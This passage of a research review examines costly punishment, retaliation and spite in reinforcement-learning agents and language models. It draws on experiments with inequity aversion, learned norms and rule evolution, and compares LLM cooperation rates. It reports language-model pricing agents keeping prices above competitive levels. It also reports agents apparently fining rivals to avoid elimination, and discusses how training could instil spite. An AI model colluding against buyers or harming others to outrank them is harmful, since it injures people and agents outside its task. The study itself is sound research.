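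The price war is less clearly costly punishment. Both firms earn less during the war than they did at high prices, but once a rival has cut its price, a firm may well earn more by cutting its own than by keeping it high. Part of the retaliation may therefore be self-protection, as with defection in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. To measure the cost, a researcher would have to compare the firm's profit in each period of the war with the most it could have earned in that period, given its rival's price.

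These price wars protect cooperation between sellers, and that cooperation raises prices for buyers. Retaliation that solves a social dilemma for the agents in a game can therefore harm people outside it.

Economists disagree about how much strategy lies behind such results. Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?*, studied learning algorithms that buy and sell stored electricity. They argue that apparent collusion may arise because the algorithms explore too little, not because they are sophisticated. Language models can also keep prices high without being trained on the market. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, found that pricing agents built on GPT-4 quickly set prices above the competitive level, partly to avoid price wars. Small changes in the wording of their instructions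 had a large effect on prices.

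## Reinforcement-learning agents given a motive to sanction

Agents that maximise their own reward rarely learn to punish when doing so lowers that reward, so some designers add a motive for punishing. They make agents averse to falling behind others, reward them for punishing what the group punishes, or write a rule that punishes automatically. Groups of such agents often cooperate more, but this depends heavily on whom the motive leads them to punish. In some of these experiments, punishing also brings the punisher a net gain.

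### Agents averse to being behind or ahead

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, built the Fehr–Schmidt utility into the reward. In a simulated world, agents eat apples at different moments, so comparing their latest rewards would mean little. Each agent j therefore has a record e_j, a running total in which older rewards count for less:

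new e_j = γλ × old e_j + r_j

Here r_j is the reward from the game at the current step, and γλ is a number below 1 that sets how quickly past rewards fade. Agent i then learns from

u_i = r_i − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(e_j − e_i, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(e_i − e_j, 0)

The sums run over the other N − 1 agents. The weight α applies to being behind and β to being ahead, which Hughes and colleagues loosely compare to envy and guilt. They got their best results with α = 5 and β = 0.05.

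Five agents played each game and could see one another's records. Each could fire a beam that took 1 point from the agent firing it and 50 from the target. An apple was worth 1 point. The designers supplied the aversion and the beam, and the agents had to learn whom to punish and when. Ordinary learners with the same beam failed to cooperate in either of the two main games.

In Harvest, where apples never grow back in a patch that agents have stripped bare, one agent averse to being behind, among the five, was enough to make the harvest sustainable. When another agent pulls ahead by taking too many apples, the averse agent fines it at once, and the fined agent can avoid further fines by taking fewer.

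The same aversion did not help in Cleanup, where apples grow only if some agents leave the orchard to clean the water supply. A fine for staying in the orchard makes eating apples less attractive, but it does not make cleaning more attractive. Aversion to being ahead helped much more, because an agent that is ahead can quickly reduce the penalty in its reward by cleaning, which produces apples for the others. In groups of five such agents, two ended up doing most of the cleaning.

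Aversion to being ahead helped only slightly in Harvest, where an agent's lead depends on the changing layout of the apples and doesn't reliably show whether the agent is overharvesting. To help, this aversion also has to be common in the group, because agents without it can exploit those that have it.

The size of the fine helps explain how a single agent could police a group. In the earlier public goods example, with a ratio of 3 to 1, a lone inequity-averse contributor gained nothing by fining a free rider. Suppose one agent in Harvest leads the averse agent by g points, and the other three are level with the averse agent. With α = 5 and four other agents, each point of disadvantage costs the averse agent 1.25. The fine wipes out the lead, but the averse agent pays 1 point and falls 1 point behind three others. It therefore gains immediately if

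1.25 × g > 1 + 3 × 1.25

This holds once the lead reaches about four apples. A fine of 3 points would close the gap by only 2 and would not be worth its cost.

Such large fines are also wasteful, because each one destroys 51 points, as much as the group earns from 51 apples. In Harvest, groups of averse agents ate many more apples than groups of ordinary learners, but lost much of the gain to fines.

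When Hughes and colleagues delayed the signal that an agent was behind, so that it no longer coincided with overharvesting, the agents did not develop effective policing.

In another of their games, two players collected apples in separate rooms, and one started with twice as many. The poorer player could press a button that removed all the apples the richer one had not yet collected. Ordinary learners didn't press it, but agents averse to being behind did, although they gained no apples by it. The richer player had broken no norm. The agents in Harvest probably punished overharvesting only because it made others richer, so they might also have fined an agent that got ahead by luck.

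### Learning what the group punishes

Inequity-averse agents need to see one another's rewards, which companies running competing systems might not want to share. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) describes agents that need to see only one another's punishments. They punish by zapping a nearby agent, which freezes it for 25 steps and marks it. A second zap while the mark lasts removes the target for 25 steps and takes 10 points from it, but the punisher loses only time.

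Whenever one agent has another in range, the program records what the first agent saw and whether it fired. All agents receive these records. Each uses them to train a classifier, a neural network that estimates from a single image whether the group would punish in that situation. An agent that fires then receives an extra reward:

+α if its classifier puts the probability of punishment at 0.5 or more, and −β if it puts it lower

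The bonus α and penalty β are separate from the weights in the inequity-aversion formula, and in most experiments β was twice α. An agent that doesn't fire receives neither, so nothing directly penalises it for leaving punishment to others. The designers built in the motive to punish as the group does, and the agents learned which behaviour the group punishes.

In the larger of two games, 16 agents tend red, green and blue berries. Berries of a colour grow faster when that colour fills more of the field, so the group does best if everyone plants the same one. Half the agents get twice as much reward from red berries as from the others, and half get twice as much from green. Agents also have an incentive to free-ride by eating while others plant. Each agent takes on the colour of the berries it last planted, or turns grey after eating, so the others can recognise free riders.

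With the classifier, groups agreed on one colour more often and earned more on average over 20 runs. They zapped about as often as before but were more likely to target agents that did not plant the dominant colour, so the improvement came from the change in targets.

Some groups settled on blue, which no agent preferred. The classifier's training helps explain how this can happen. Vinitsky and colleagues gave zaps and non-zaps equal total weight, although most encounters pass without a zap. The classifier therefore tends to flag any behaviour that agents zap more often than average, even if they rarely zap it.

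Suppose agents zap at random in about 2 percent of encounters, but by chance they zap red planters 2.4 percent of the time and blue planters 1.6 percent. The classifiers will flag red planting. Agents then receive a bonus for zapping red planters and a penalty for zapping blue ones, so a small chance difference becomes a strong norm. The classifiers are not trained on the rewards from the berries.

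A blue field may still be better than no agreement, because berries grow faster when they are all one colour. But if an ordinary berry is worth 1 point, berries average 1.5 points in a red or green field and 1 point in a blue one. An agent that tries to change the colour on its own gets zapped, so the group can stay with blue even though every agent would do at least as well with red or green.

The same process could lead agents to punish cooperation. Vinitsky and colleagues normally stopped training the classifiers after 50 million steps. When they let training continue in a cleaning game, the group's earnings rose early and then fell quickly. One explanation they offer is that free riding became rare while agents still fired some random shots, so more of those shots hit cooperators and the classifiers learned to flag cooperation. Another is that the classifiers forgot how to recognise free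 riding once examples of it stopped appearing. The experiment does not show which explanation is right.

Freezing the classifiers prevented this decline, but it also fixes whatever norm each agent has learned by then, useful or not. Vinitsky and colleagues warn that in some games their agents might learn only harmful or deeply unfair norms.

A later test had a clearly harmful result. In *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026) ran a version of the norm classifier in the Coin Game, where two agents earn points by collecting coins and lose points when the other takes coins of their colour. Both agents earned the bonus by punishing every action and never learned to collect coins.

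### A pointless taboo that sped up learning

*Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) fixed the norms in advance and studied how agents learn to enforce and obey them. Eight agents at a time collect berries worth 4 points each, but one kind is poisonous. A hundred steps after an agent eats a poisonous berry, the other berries it eats become worth only 1 point each. The delay makes it hard for agents to learn which berry caused the loss.

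Köster and colleagues compared a world without taboos, a world with a taboo on a poisonous berry, and a world with taboos on both that berry and a harmless one. An agent that eats a taboo berry is marked with a colour that only the other agents can see. Agents can punish each other with a beam that takes 35 points from the target. The punisher loses 20 points, or gains 15 if the target is marked.

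Agents learned to avoid the poison with either set of taboos, but never without taboos. After the early stages of training, groups with taboos also earned more than groups without them, even after subtracting the cost of punishment. Groups with the pointless second taboo earned the most for part of the training. When Köster and colleagues divided training into ten stages, these groups had a significant advantage in the fourth, fifth and sixth, though the advantage in the sixth was not significant after correction for multiple tests. An earlier version of the work, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020), also reported better results for these groups in the middle of training.

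They attribute this to practice. An agent has to learn separately which berries to avoid, but it can punish any violation with the same skills of noticing a mark, chasing the marked agent and aiming the beam. With two taboo berries, agents break more rules early on, so others get more practice at punishing. Punishment then becomes faster and more reliable, which makes it easier to learn to avoid the poison.

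The order in which behaviour changed fits this explanation. Agents first stopped punishing unmarked players, then became better at punishing marked ones, and only then ate fewer taboo berries.

Köster and colleagues also tested agents outside training by placing each one in an otherwise empty room with a single object for up to 30 steps. Agents trained with both taboos were quicker to punish a marked player and more inclined to avoid the poisonous berry. Correlations between populations give less consistent support. With only the useful taboo, populations that punished more early in training spent less time poisoned later (correlation −0.79). With both taboos, the correlation was −0.39 and not statistically significant.

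A more direct test of whether the second taboo helps by providing practice would first train agents to punish marked players and then give them only the useful taboo. If practice is the reason, adding the second taboo should bring these agents little benefit. The skill was also easy to transfer because breaking either taboo produced the same mark. Agents that had to work out whether someone had broken a rule might gain less from enforcing a pointless one.

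### Is rewarded punishment still costly?

Whether Köster and colleagues' agents engage in costly punishment depends on what the 15 points represent. Köster and colleagues describe the reward for punishing as a model of either an internal motive or an external payment. If it is an internal motive, the punisher gives up 20 points and gets satisfaction worth 35, for a net gain of 15. This is still costly punishment, because people who pay to punish presumably get satisfaction from it too.

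If the 35 points added to the punisher's reward are interpreted as an external payment, punishment is profitable. Köster and colleagues give the example of medieval Iceland, where anyone could take an outlaw's property. The payoffs fit this example well because the target also loses 35 points, as if the punisher gave up 20 points to take 35 from the target. The agents learn only from their total reward, so they behave the same way whether the added points represent a payment or a motive to punish.

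The interpretation of the punisher's reward affects how much the group gains. Köster and colleagues include this reward in the group's earnings, so punishing a marked agent lowers the total by 20 points. If 35 points of the reward are only satisfaction, the material loss is 55 points and the pointless taboo has a smaller benefit. Vinitsky and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by leaving their bonus out of the group's earnings.

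Even profitable punishment takes time. If chasing a marked agent means missing four healthy berries, the punisher gives up 16 points to earn 15.

*Learning to Penalize Other Learning Agents* (Schmid, Belzner and Linnhoff-Popien, 2021) removes the cost of punishing by giving the whole fine to the punisher. At each step, the program pairs agents at random. Each agent chooses whether to cooperate and, at the same time, which of its partner's possible moves to penalise, if any. If the partner makes that move, the fine passes from the partner to the agent.

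With fines, more than 90 percent of agents cooperated in groups of 32, 64 and 128, whereas cooperation was low and unstable without them. The fines also remove the incentive to leave punishment to others, because only the punisher collects them.

But agents can also profit by penalising cooperators. In groups of 64 with a fine of 160 points, about 50 agents ended up cooperating and penalising defection, about 10 cooperated but penalised cooperation, and about 4 defected and penalised cooperation. With roughly 60 cooperators and 4 defectors, penalising cooperation brings in about 15 times as much as penalising defection, so most agents were passing up a large profit.

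The agents may have stopped exploring before they learned to penalise cooperators. The share of random choices fell from 100 percent to almost zero over the 4,000 training steps. Schmid and colleagues suggest that two-player groups settled on cooperation for the same reason, even though the game had no stable equilibrium. If so, agents that kept exploring might learn to penalise cooperators, and cooperation could break down.

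The table shows how one punishment changes the points in each experiment. In the bracketed figures for Köster and colleagues, the reward for punishing counts only as satisfaction.

| Experiment | Motive supplied | Punisher | Target | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hughes and colleagues | Aversion to being behind | −1 | −50 | −51 |
| Vinitsky and colleagues | Bonus for punishing as the group does | Time | Time, and 10 points for a second zap | Time, and 10 points for a second zap |
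| Köster and colleagues, marked target | Reward for punishing | +15 (−20) | −35 | −20 (−55) |
| Schmid and colleagues, 64 agents | Punisher keeps the fine | +160 | −160 | 0 |
| Tang and colleagues, Coin Game | Automatic rule | Up to −1.1 | Up to −1.1 | Up to −2.2 |

### A rule that stops punishing when it fails

Tang and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume that punishing benefits the punisher. In their main experiments, punishing lowers the punisher's reward as much as the target's, a much worse ratio for the punisher than in most human experiments. Their method, Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation, compensates for this by controlling when and how severely agents punish.

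Each agent first trains a network to predict which of another agent's actions would most reduce its own reward. With k possible actions, an action counts as defection if the network gives it a probability above 1/k. Defection therefore covers harm to the punisher, even if the action breaks no shared norm.

More harmful actions bring larger fines. The size of the fine is the probability the network gives the chosen action divided by the highest probability it gives any action. In a public goods game with partial contributions, contributing nothing brought the full fine, the two partial contributions brought 79 and 70 percent of it, and contributing everything brought none.

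A second rule sets the probability of punishing a defection. It divides time into windows of equal length and punishes every defection in the first two. After that, the probability is

p = 1 − (windows in which punishment failed) / (windows assessed so far)

Punishment counts as a failure if the opponent's rate of defection does not fall from one window to the next, or stays close to its past average. A rate already near zero never counts as a failure. If punishment has failed in two of five windows, the agent punishes 60 percent of defections, and if it has failed in all five, the agent stops punishing. The agent punishes more often again if later punishments work.

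These formulas determine whether the agents punish, so the agents learn only how to play the game while paying and receiving fines. This avoids the main obstacle for ordinary learners, which is that they stop punishing when it lowers their reward.

It also explains why the cost to the punisher matters so little. In Tang and colleagues' public goods game, five players each decide whether to contribute 1 point, and the program triples the pot and shares it equally. A contributor gets back 0.6 and so loses 0.4. If the four others each fine a defector δ, contributing is better when

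4 × δ > 0.4

A fine above 0.1 is therefore enough. The cost of punishing others does not affect this threshold because an agent bears it whether or not it contributes. In simulations, all agents cooperated when the fine was at least 0.3, even if each fine cost the punisher 1.4. An agent free to choose whether to punish would have little reason to give up 1.4 to take 0.3 from another agent.

Tang and colleagues then compared their method with seven others in four simulated worlds, with five runs each. Their agents learned to cooperate in all four. D3C, a method in which agents mix their rewards, also did well in three, but it did worse than ordinary learners in the fourth, a foraging game based on the poisonous-berry experiment. Schmid and colleagues' method did worse than ordinary learners in three of the worlds, because its agents pursued fines and neglected the game.

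One of the other methods used a separate network to decide whom to punish and trained it to maximise the whole group's reward. It failed too, even though it was not trained to put the punisher's own reward first. This suggests that the punisher's own loss of reward is not the only obstacle, and that learning which punishments help the group is also hard.

The comparison favours the new method in one respect, since several of the others had to learn to punish while it had a built-in rule. The scores also leave out fines and the cost of imposing them. Tang and colleagues tested which parts of the rule mattered by removing them one at a time:

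| Group reward, excluding fines and their cost | Coin Game | Snow clearing | Stag hunt | Foraging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 24.6 | 119.6 | 19.0 | 439.3 |
| Every defection punished | 24.6 | 119.5 | 19.0 | 438.8 |
| Untrained defection network | 0.01 | 31.8 | 0.01 | 60.6 |

Nearly all of the method's effect came from punishing the right actions. Adjusting the probability of punishment hardly mattered when agents played copies of themselves, because the copies soon learned to avoid fines and left little to punish. It did matter against a program that always defected, where the full method gradually stopped imposing useless fines while the version that punished every defection kept imposing them.

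An agent that punishes only to deter should behave this way, but here the designers wrote the behaviour into the rule. The rule also gives opponents a reason to keep defecting, since those that do will eventually escape punishment. Tang and colleagues tested fixed programs and learners that came to cooperate, but did not test an opponent trained to keep defecting until the punishment stopped.

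## Where a punitive disposition would come from: human text or multi-agent training

Designers can give a reinforcement-learning agent a motive to punish, but nobody deliberately gives one to a language model. If a language model has such a motive, it probably comes from human text or from training among other agents. For the models tested so far, human text is the more likely source. Ordinary reinforcement learning in social dilemmas tends to make language models greedy, although methods that account for the partner's reactions can teach them to retaliate. Most models are also trained to be harmless assistants, which could weaken or redirect a punitive habit.

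### The argument from human text

The argument that models learn to punish from text has three premises:

1. Human text is full of reciprocity and punishment.
2. Models that learn to predict this text also learn to behave that way.
3. Later training leaves the behaviour in place.

People write a lot about revenge and punishment, in novels, court reports and papers on the ultimatum game. They also write about forgiveness and about punishing the wrong person, so we can't predict whom a model will punish from the amount of such text. A model could also learn hostility from text without learning to punish. The Center on Long-Term Risk notes that human negotiators often overestimate how much their interests conflict, and a model that imitates them could treat a shared problem as a contest.

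If a punitive disposition comes from human text, it might vary with the language of the prompt, because punishment varies so much between societies. Antisocial punishment was more common in Athens than in Boston, so a model might fine generous players more often when prompted in Greek than in English. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, by Felipe Affonso, cites a 2025 study by Huynh and colleagues as evidence that cooperation in language models depends on linguistic and cultural context. This is only weak evidence about punishment, because models that cooperate a lot don't necessarily punish a lot.

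The evidence that models learn to punish from text is good but indirect. The older text-davinci-002 rejected roughly the same offers that people reject, and GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 pay to fine unfair players. A habit copied from text could also explain why most of the models in Bin Tareaf's study failed to adjust properly to altered payoffs, and why models punished more when asked for an emotion rating.

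However, DeepSeek-V3 imitated human punishment only roughly, since it largely ignored the cost of punishing, which people take into account. Stories usually describe someone punishing an unfair act, but rarely what that person would have done if punishing had cost twice as much. A model could therefore learn to punish unfair acts more easily than it learns when punishing costs too much.

The most direct test would use base models, which are trained to predict text but not to act as assistants. Teo compared base and instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 models in the public goods game without punishment. The instruction-tuned models contributed more in the first round, and no other setting affected first contributions as much. But the prompts also differed: the tuned models were asked how many tokens to contribute, while the base models completed a sentence that stopped just before the number. Teo's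 results with punishment cover only the tuned models, so they can't show whether the tendency to fine generous players came from text or from later training.

### What assistant training changes

To turn a base model into an assistant, developers train it on examples of good answers and on ratings of its own answers. This training discourages harming others, and a fine harms the player who receives it. The training may also make models more reluctant to act, and in most punishment games doing nothing means not punishing. Affonso cites a 2025 study by Cheung and colleagues in which such training strengthened models' preference for inaction in moral decisions. The preference reached 45 percentage points, compared with 5 in people.

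The same training could encourage punishment on someone else's behalf if raters prefer answers that condemn unfairness. That would fit the behavior of GPT-4o, which punished far more often as an observer than as a victim, although the two games involved different wrongs.

The effect may also vary between model families. *Whose Norms?* (2026) examined how models weigh cultural norms against personal preferences. Instruction tuning made Llama models, and to a slight degree Qwen models, more willing to side with personal preferences, while DeepSeek and Mistral models became more inclined to follow the cultural norm. Following a norm is different from giving up some of one's own payoff to enforce it, though a model that gives norms more weight might also enforce them more.

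Affonso's results suggest that developers' choices strongly affect how much a model cooperates. In OpenAI's Mini line, cooperation fell from 50.3 percent for GPT-4o Mini to 38.5 for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3 for GPT-5 Mini. In Google's Flash line, it rose from 8.3 percent for Gemini 2.0 to 28.5 for Gemini 2.5 and 56.8 for Gemini 3. Among larger models, it rose from 23.0 percent for GPT-5.3 to 48.4 for GPT-5.4, and fell from 56.2 for Gemini 3 Pro to 35.7 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

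The stock of human text can't have changed much between releases. Affonso attributes the differences mainly to assistant training, but changes in the selection of text or in model size could also explain them. The next table shows how often some of the models cooperated, depending on what the partner had just done.

| Model | After partner cooperated | After partner defected | In the last of ten rounds |
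|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.8% | 4.8% | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.8% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 14.3% | 22.2% | – |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | 0.5% |

The more cooperative models almost always defected right after their partner defected. Assistant training has therefore not removed this kind of retaliation from Anthropic's, Google's or OpenAI's models, though it usually doesn't lower the retaliating player's own payoff. Llama-3.3-70B instead cooperated more with partners that had just defected.

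Affonso calls the Gemini 3 models grudge-holders and the Claude models strict reciprocators, because the Claude models cooperated slightly more often after a defection. The data hardly support this distinction for the larger models, since Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated after a defection about 8 times out of 179 and Gemini 3 Pro about 5 times out of 181. Rarely cooperating right after a defection also isn't evidence of a grudge, because tit for tat never does so, yet it resumes cooperating as soon as its partner does. To detect a grudge, a researcher would have to look at how a model treats partners that defected earlier and then went back to cooperating.

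The models differ more clearly in the last round, where Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro never cooperated and Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated more than half the time. If punishment followed the same pattern, the Gemini models would stop paying to fine others once fines could no longer influence anyone. Affonso's 38 games included third-party punishment. The paper gives no results for it, but the public dataset should contain the decisions. The frontier models played each game only once against each opponent, so all these figures are rough, and newer models may behave differently.

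### The argument from multi-agent training

A language model could also learn to punish from training among other agents, if three things are true:

1. Punishment can pay when the same partners meet repeatedly.
2. Training finds this out.
3. The habit outlasts the conditions that made it pay.

Punishment can raise the punisher's payoff, as the worked public goods example showed, but agents that start with no learned behavior rarely keep fining long enough to learn this. Pricing algorithms that learned to start price wars are only a partial exception, since a price cut may be profitable immediately.

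Unlike agents trained from scratch, language models may already punish reliably before multi-agent training begins. Their partners could then learn to cooperate, after which punishing would leave the models better off. Multi-agent training might therefore preserve a disposition to punish that first came from human text.

Ordinary training does not seem to work that way. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained several open-weight language models in three two-player dilemmas. One was a repeated prisoner's dilemma whose prompt never named the game and called the moves A and B. Each model learned only from its own reward. The models began with cooperative tendencies, but in all three dilemmas their rewards settled at the level two greedy players would get. Whatever reciprocity they had learned from text did not prevent this.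 The greedy agents could also exploit GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model from 2025, which was too cooperative when run with little reasoning.

Other learning rules do produce retaliation. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes an early example from 2018, when Foerster and colleagues built agents that account for how their own moves will change what an opponent learns. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, these agents surprised their designers by learning tit for tat, while ordinary learners kept defecting. Calculating this effect on the opponent is too slow for large language models, so Piche and colleagues used a simpler method called Advantage Alignment.

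An agent's advantage from a move is how much better things went for it than they did on average. Ordinary training makes a move more likely if the agent's own advantage was positive. Advantage Alignment uses this sum instead:

own advantage + β × γ × partner's advantage × own recent record

The recent record is the sum of the agent's earlier advantages in the same game, with less weight on older ones. The discount factor γ reduces the value of later rewards, and β sets how much the partner's result counts.

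Suppose an agent has done badly, so that β × γ × recent record is −0.5. For a move with an advantage of −1 for the agent and −3 for its partner, the sum is −1 + (−3) × (−0.5) = 0.5. Because the sum is positive, the agent learns to make the move more often, even though doing so lowers its own reward. If the agent has done well and the product is +0.5, the sum is −2.5 and the agent learns to avoid the move.

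The formula in effect puts a negative weight (spite) on the other player's payoff after bad results and a positive weight (generosity) after good ones. It resembles Levine's model, in which this weight depends on the other player's character. But the record of recent results doesn't show who caused the bad ones. To remove some of the effect of luck, Piche and colleagues compared each game with others that began from the same random seed.

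Piche and colleagues report that agents trained with this method cooperated, punished greedy partners and resisted exploitation. However, none of the three games includes a separate fine, and a player may lose no points by punishing a greedy partner. In one game, two players claim shares of several kinds of item. If their claims to an item exceed the supply, they divide it in proportion to what each claimed. Suppose there are ten hats, worth 10 points each to Ana and 1 to Ben, and ten books, worth 1 point each to Ana and 10 to Ben. If Ana claims only the hats and Ben claims everything, she gets 50 points and he gets 105. If Ana punishes him by claiming everything too, they each get 55 points.

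| Claims | Ana's points | Ben's points |
|---|---|---|
| Ana claims the hats and Ben the books | 100 | 100 |
| Ana claims everything and Ben only the books | 105 | 50 |
| Both claim everything | 55 | 55 |

When Ben retaliates against Ana's greed by claiming everything too, she loses 50 points and he gains 5, so he doesn't give up any points to punish her. Advantage Alignment could in principle teach a model to give up its own points to fine another player, and adding a fine to these games would test that.

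It is also uncertain whether such a habit would persist after it stopped being useful. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives one reason it might. If all agents cooperate because a single defection would bring endless defection in return, nobody defects, so the harsh response never occurs and training never corrects it for being too harsh. But agents can lose behaviour they never use. Vinitsky and colleagues suspected that their agents forgot how to recognise free riding once it became rare.

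### Rules that agents write and rules that a search finds

*Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, May 2026) compared what agents choose for themselves with what selection favours. The study placed six copies of GPT-OSS-120B in each of three settings: a grid world with two building projects, a public goods game and a trading market. After every ten turns, an overseer eliminated the agent that was doing worst, which in the public goods game was the one with the least wealth.

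Some groups had no rules. Others deliberated, which meant that every ten turns each agent could propose up to two changes to a shared set of rules, and the majority decided. Another set of groups received fixed rules from an evolutionary search. In the search, GPT-OSS-120B wrote and revised rule sets over 30 iterations, and a program tested them in simulations and kept those that scored well. The score was

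0.5 × productivity + 0.3 × survival − 0.2 × conflict

Each figure in the table is an average over ten runs.

| Score | No rules | Deliberation | Evolved rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| Public goods | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| Trading | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.44 |

The evolved rules for the public goods game required agents to contribute all 10 of their tokens, to announce that they would do so, and to pay 1 token to punish a player who had contributed less. Each token spent on punishment took 3 from the target. Niranjani and colleagues report that agents did not propose peer punishment in any of the 30 deliberation runs. They conclude that a self-governing group is reluctant to make rules for punishing its own members.

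The agents were willing to write sanctions that someone else would carry out. In 29 of the 30 runs, the final rules included administrative penalties, such as a 5 percent reduction for contributing too little, though nobody in the simulation enforced them. The agents did not include a duty to pay for punishment themselves.

The number 30 also overstates the evidence, because only the ten public goods runs had an action for punishing at a cost, though agents in the grid world could attack or steal. The published count covers only rules that the agents adopted, so it would miss any proposal they voted down. The search prompt listed the punishment action and its cost, while the deliberation prompt asked for rule changes without listing any actions. The same model wrote both sets of rules, so the difference between them can't come from its training.

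The search doesn't show that selection favours agents who punish, either. It selected among texts and left the model's weights unchanged. GPT-OSS-120B had to generate the punishment rule before the search could keep it, and it may well have learned the idea from human text.

The rule may not have contributed to the high score. Niranjani and colleagues measure productivity as average wealth divided by what a player would earn if everyone contributed everything for all 40 rounds. The overseer eliminates a player after rounds 10, 20, 30 and 40, so the six players together complete only 180 of a possible 240 rounds, and full contribution gives a productivity of 0.75. Groups with the evolved rules averaged 0.74, so players were contributing almost everything and there was almost nobody to punish.

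The punishment rule may have deterred free riding without being used, or the instruction to contribute 10 tokens may have been enough. Running the evolved rules without the punishment rule would help show which. There was little selection pressure to remove the rule in either case, because unused punishment doesn't lower the score.

### Signs of punishment without a rule

The appendix to *Internal vs. External* lists zero conflict for every public goods run, where conflict means the share of tokens that players spent on punishment. But the published scores suggest that agents did punish one another. The clearest evidence comes from extra runs in which the pot had a multiplier of 1. Contributing then only moves tokens between players, so productivity should be 0.75 however much anyone contributes. Punishment is the only action the paper describes that destroys tokens. Each token a player spends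 on it also takes 3 from the target, so the group loses 4.

| Runs with a multiplier of 1 | Average productivity | Implied punishment tokens per run |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 0.65 | 58 |
| Deliberation | 0.73 | 11 |
| Evolved rules | 0.75 | 0 |

The overall scores are consistent with this estimate. In groups without rules, they are lower than productivity and survival alone would predict, and the difference matches what 58 punishment tokens would subtract. In the original game with a multiplier of 1.5, seven of the ten groups without rules also had productivity below 0.5, the level a group would reach by contributing nothing.

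GPT-OSS-120B therefore seems to have spent about one token per player every three rounds on punishment, though no rule instructed it to. It apparently spent less after deliberating, even though the new rules didn't mention peer punishment.

These agents may have been trying to survive rather than to enforce cooperation. The overseer eliminates the poorest, and a player who spends 1 token to remove 3 from a rival gains 2 relative to that rival. The paper doesn't report whom the agents punished. If they mostly punished whoever was closest to them in wealth, competition would be the better explanation.

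Niranjani and colleagues also tested the evolved rules with a multiplier of 0.75, where full contribution leaves each player with 7.5 tokens a round instead of 10. The agents kept contributing and scored 0.48, compared with 0.51 without rules and 0.54 with deliberation. The rules persisted after they stopped being useful only because the researchers kept them in the prompt, whereas a trained habit might change.

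### Competition and the routes to spite

Competition can make harming others worthwhile even when the harm doesn't improve anyone's behaviour. Suppose training keeps the agents that score above their rivals' average. In a group of n agents, giving up 1 point to reduce one rival's score by 3 lowers the rivals' average by 3/(n − 1). If n is below 4, this is more than the agent's own loss, so the agent gains on the average whether or not the rival has done anything wrong. In larger groups, harming a rival still helps an agent that only has to finish ahead of that rival, as an agent near the bottom does under the overseer.

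*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns about this kind of competitive selection. It is also one of four routes by which the Center on Long-Term Risk thinks training could produce spite:

- **Relative performance:** Training rewards agents for doing better than others, so a wish to harm rivals leads to high scores.
- **Commitment:** Other agents give in to an agent that they expect to accept large losses in a conflict.
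- **Imitation:** A model learns from people who retaliate even when they gain nothing by it.
- **Other failures of generalisation:** An agent applies a lesson from training to situations where it doesn't fit.

The argument from human text is that a model could learn to be punitive by imitation. Relative performance and commitment can lead to spite only when there are other agents, and commitment works only if those agents can tell that the agent is spiteful. Failures of generalisation could turn a useful habit learned from human text or multi-agent training into spite, or strengthen a slight existing tendency.

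The Center suggests selecting agents by their own scores instead of their rank, using fewer zero-sum games in training and removing vengeful examples from human data. It also suggests searching for situations that provoke spite and penalising it there. These measures could also weaken a system's ability to punish uncooperative behaviour, which the Center wants to preserve, and it says researchers still need good tests to distinguish spite from this kind of punishment. A less spiteful system might also receive worse offers from competitors, but the Center expects this effect to be small because competitors may not know how spiteful the system is. These arguments are theoretical, and the Center reports no measurements of spite in trained models.

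### An experiment that would separate the sources

To separate these sources, researchers could vary text, assistant training and multi-agent training independently in copies of one base model.

Researchers could vary the text by training some copies of a model further on invented documents about a society that fines its most generous members, and other copies on the same documents with free riders as the targets. If the copies later punish different kinds of players in a game that the documents never mention, text alone can create a punitive disposition. This would take much less work than removing every mention of punishment from a model's training data.

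Half the copies with each set of documents would then go through assistant training. All copies would receive prompts in the same format, which would avoid the problem in Teo's comparison of base and tuned models.

The multi-agent training would use repeated games in which a player can give up 1 point to fine a partner 3 points. Some copies would play with partners that contribute more after a fine, and others with partners that ignore fines. Both groups would have the same chances to punish, but only the copies with responsive partners could learn that punishing raises their own score. Other copies would skip this training, and a separate group would compete for survival, with rank deciding which copies survive.

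Finally, the researchers would stop all training and have every copy play a one-shot game with a stranger. The game would have an unfamiliar story, and the researchers would vary how much a copy must give up to punish and the order of the options. The possible targets would include a partner who had contributed as much as the copy.

| Source of the disposition | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Human text | Copies punish the kind of person that their documents present as a target, even without later training |
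| Assistant training | Copies with and without it punish at different rates after reading the same documents |
| Training in which punishment paid | Copies whose partners responded to fines punish strangers more than copies whose partners ignored them |
| Competition by rank | Copies also fine partners who contributed as much as they did |

Human text and multi-agent training could also jointly produce a punitive disposition. Ordinary reinforcement learning might preserve punishment only in copies of a model that had already learned from text to punish free riders, because other copies would stop punishing before their partners' behavior improved. Detecting this would require copies trained with every combination of text and partner, and several training runs of each, since a few lucky early fines could change what a copy learns.

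## When punishment sustains cooperation and when it escalates

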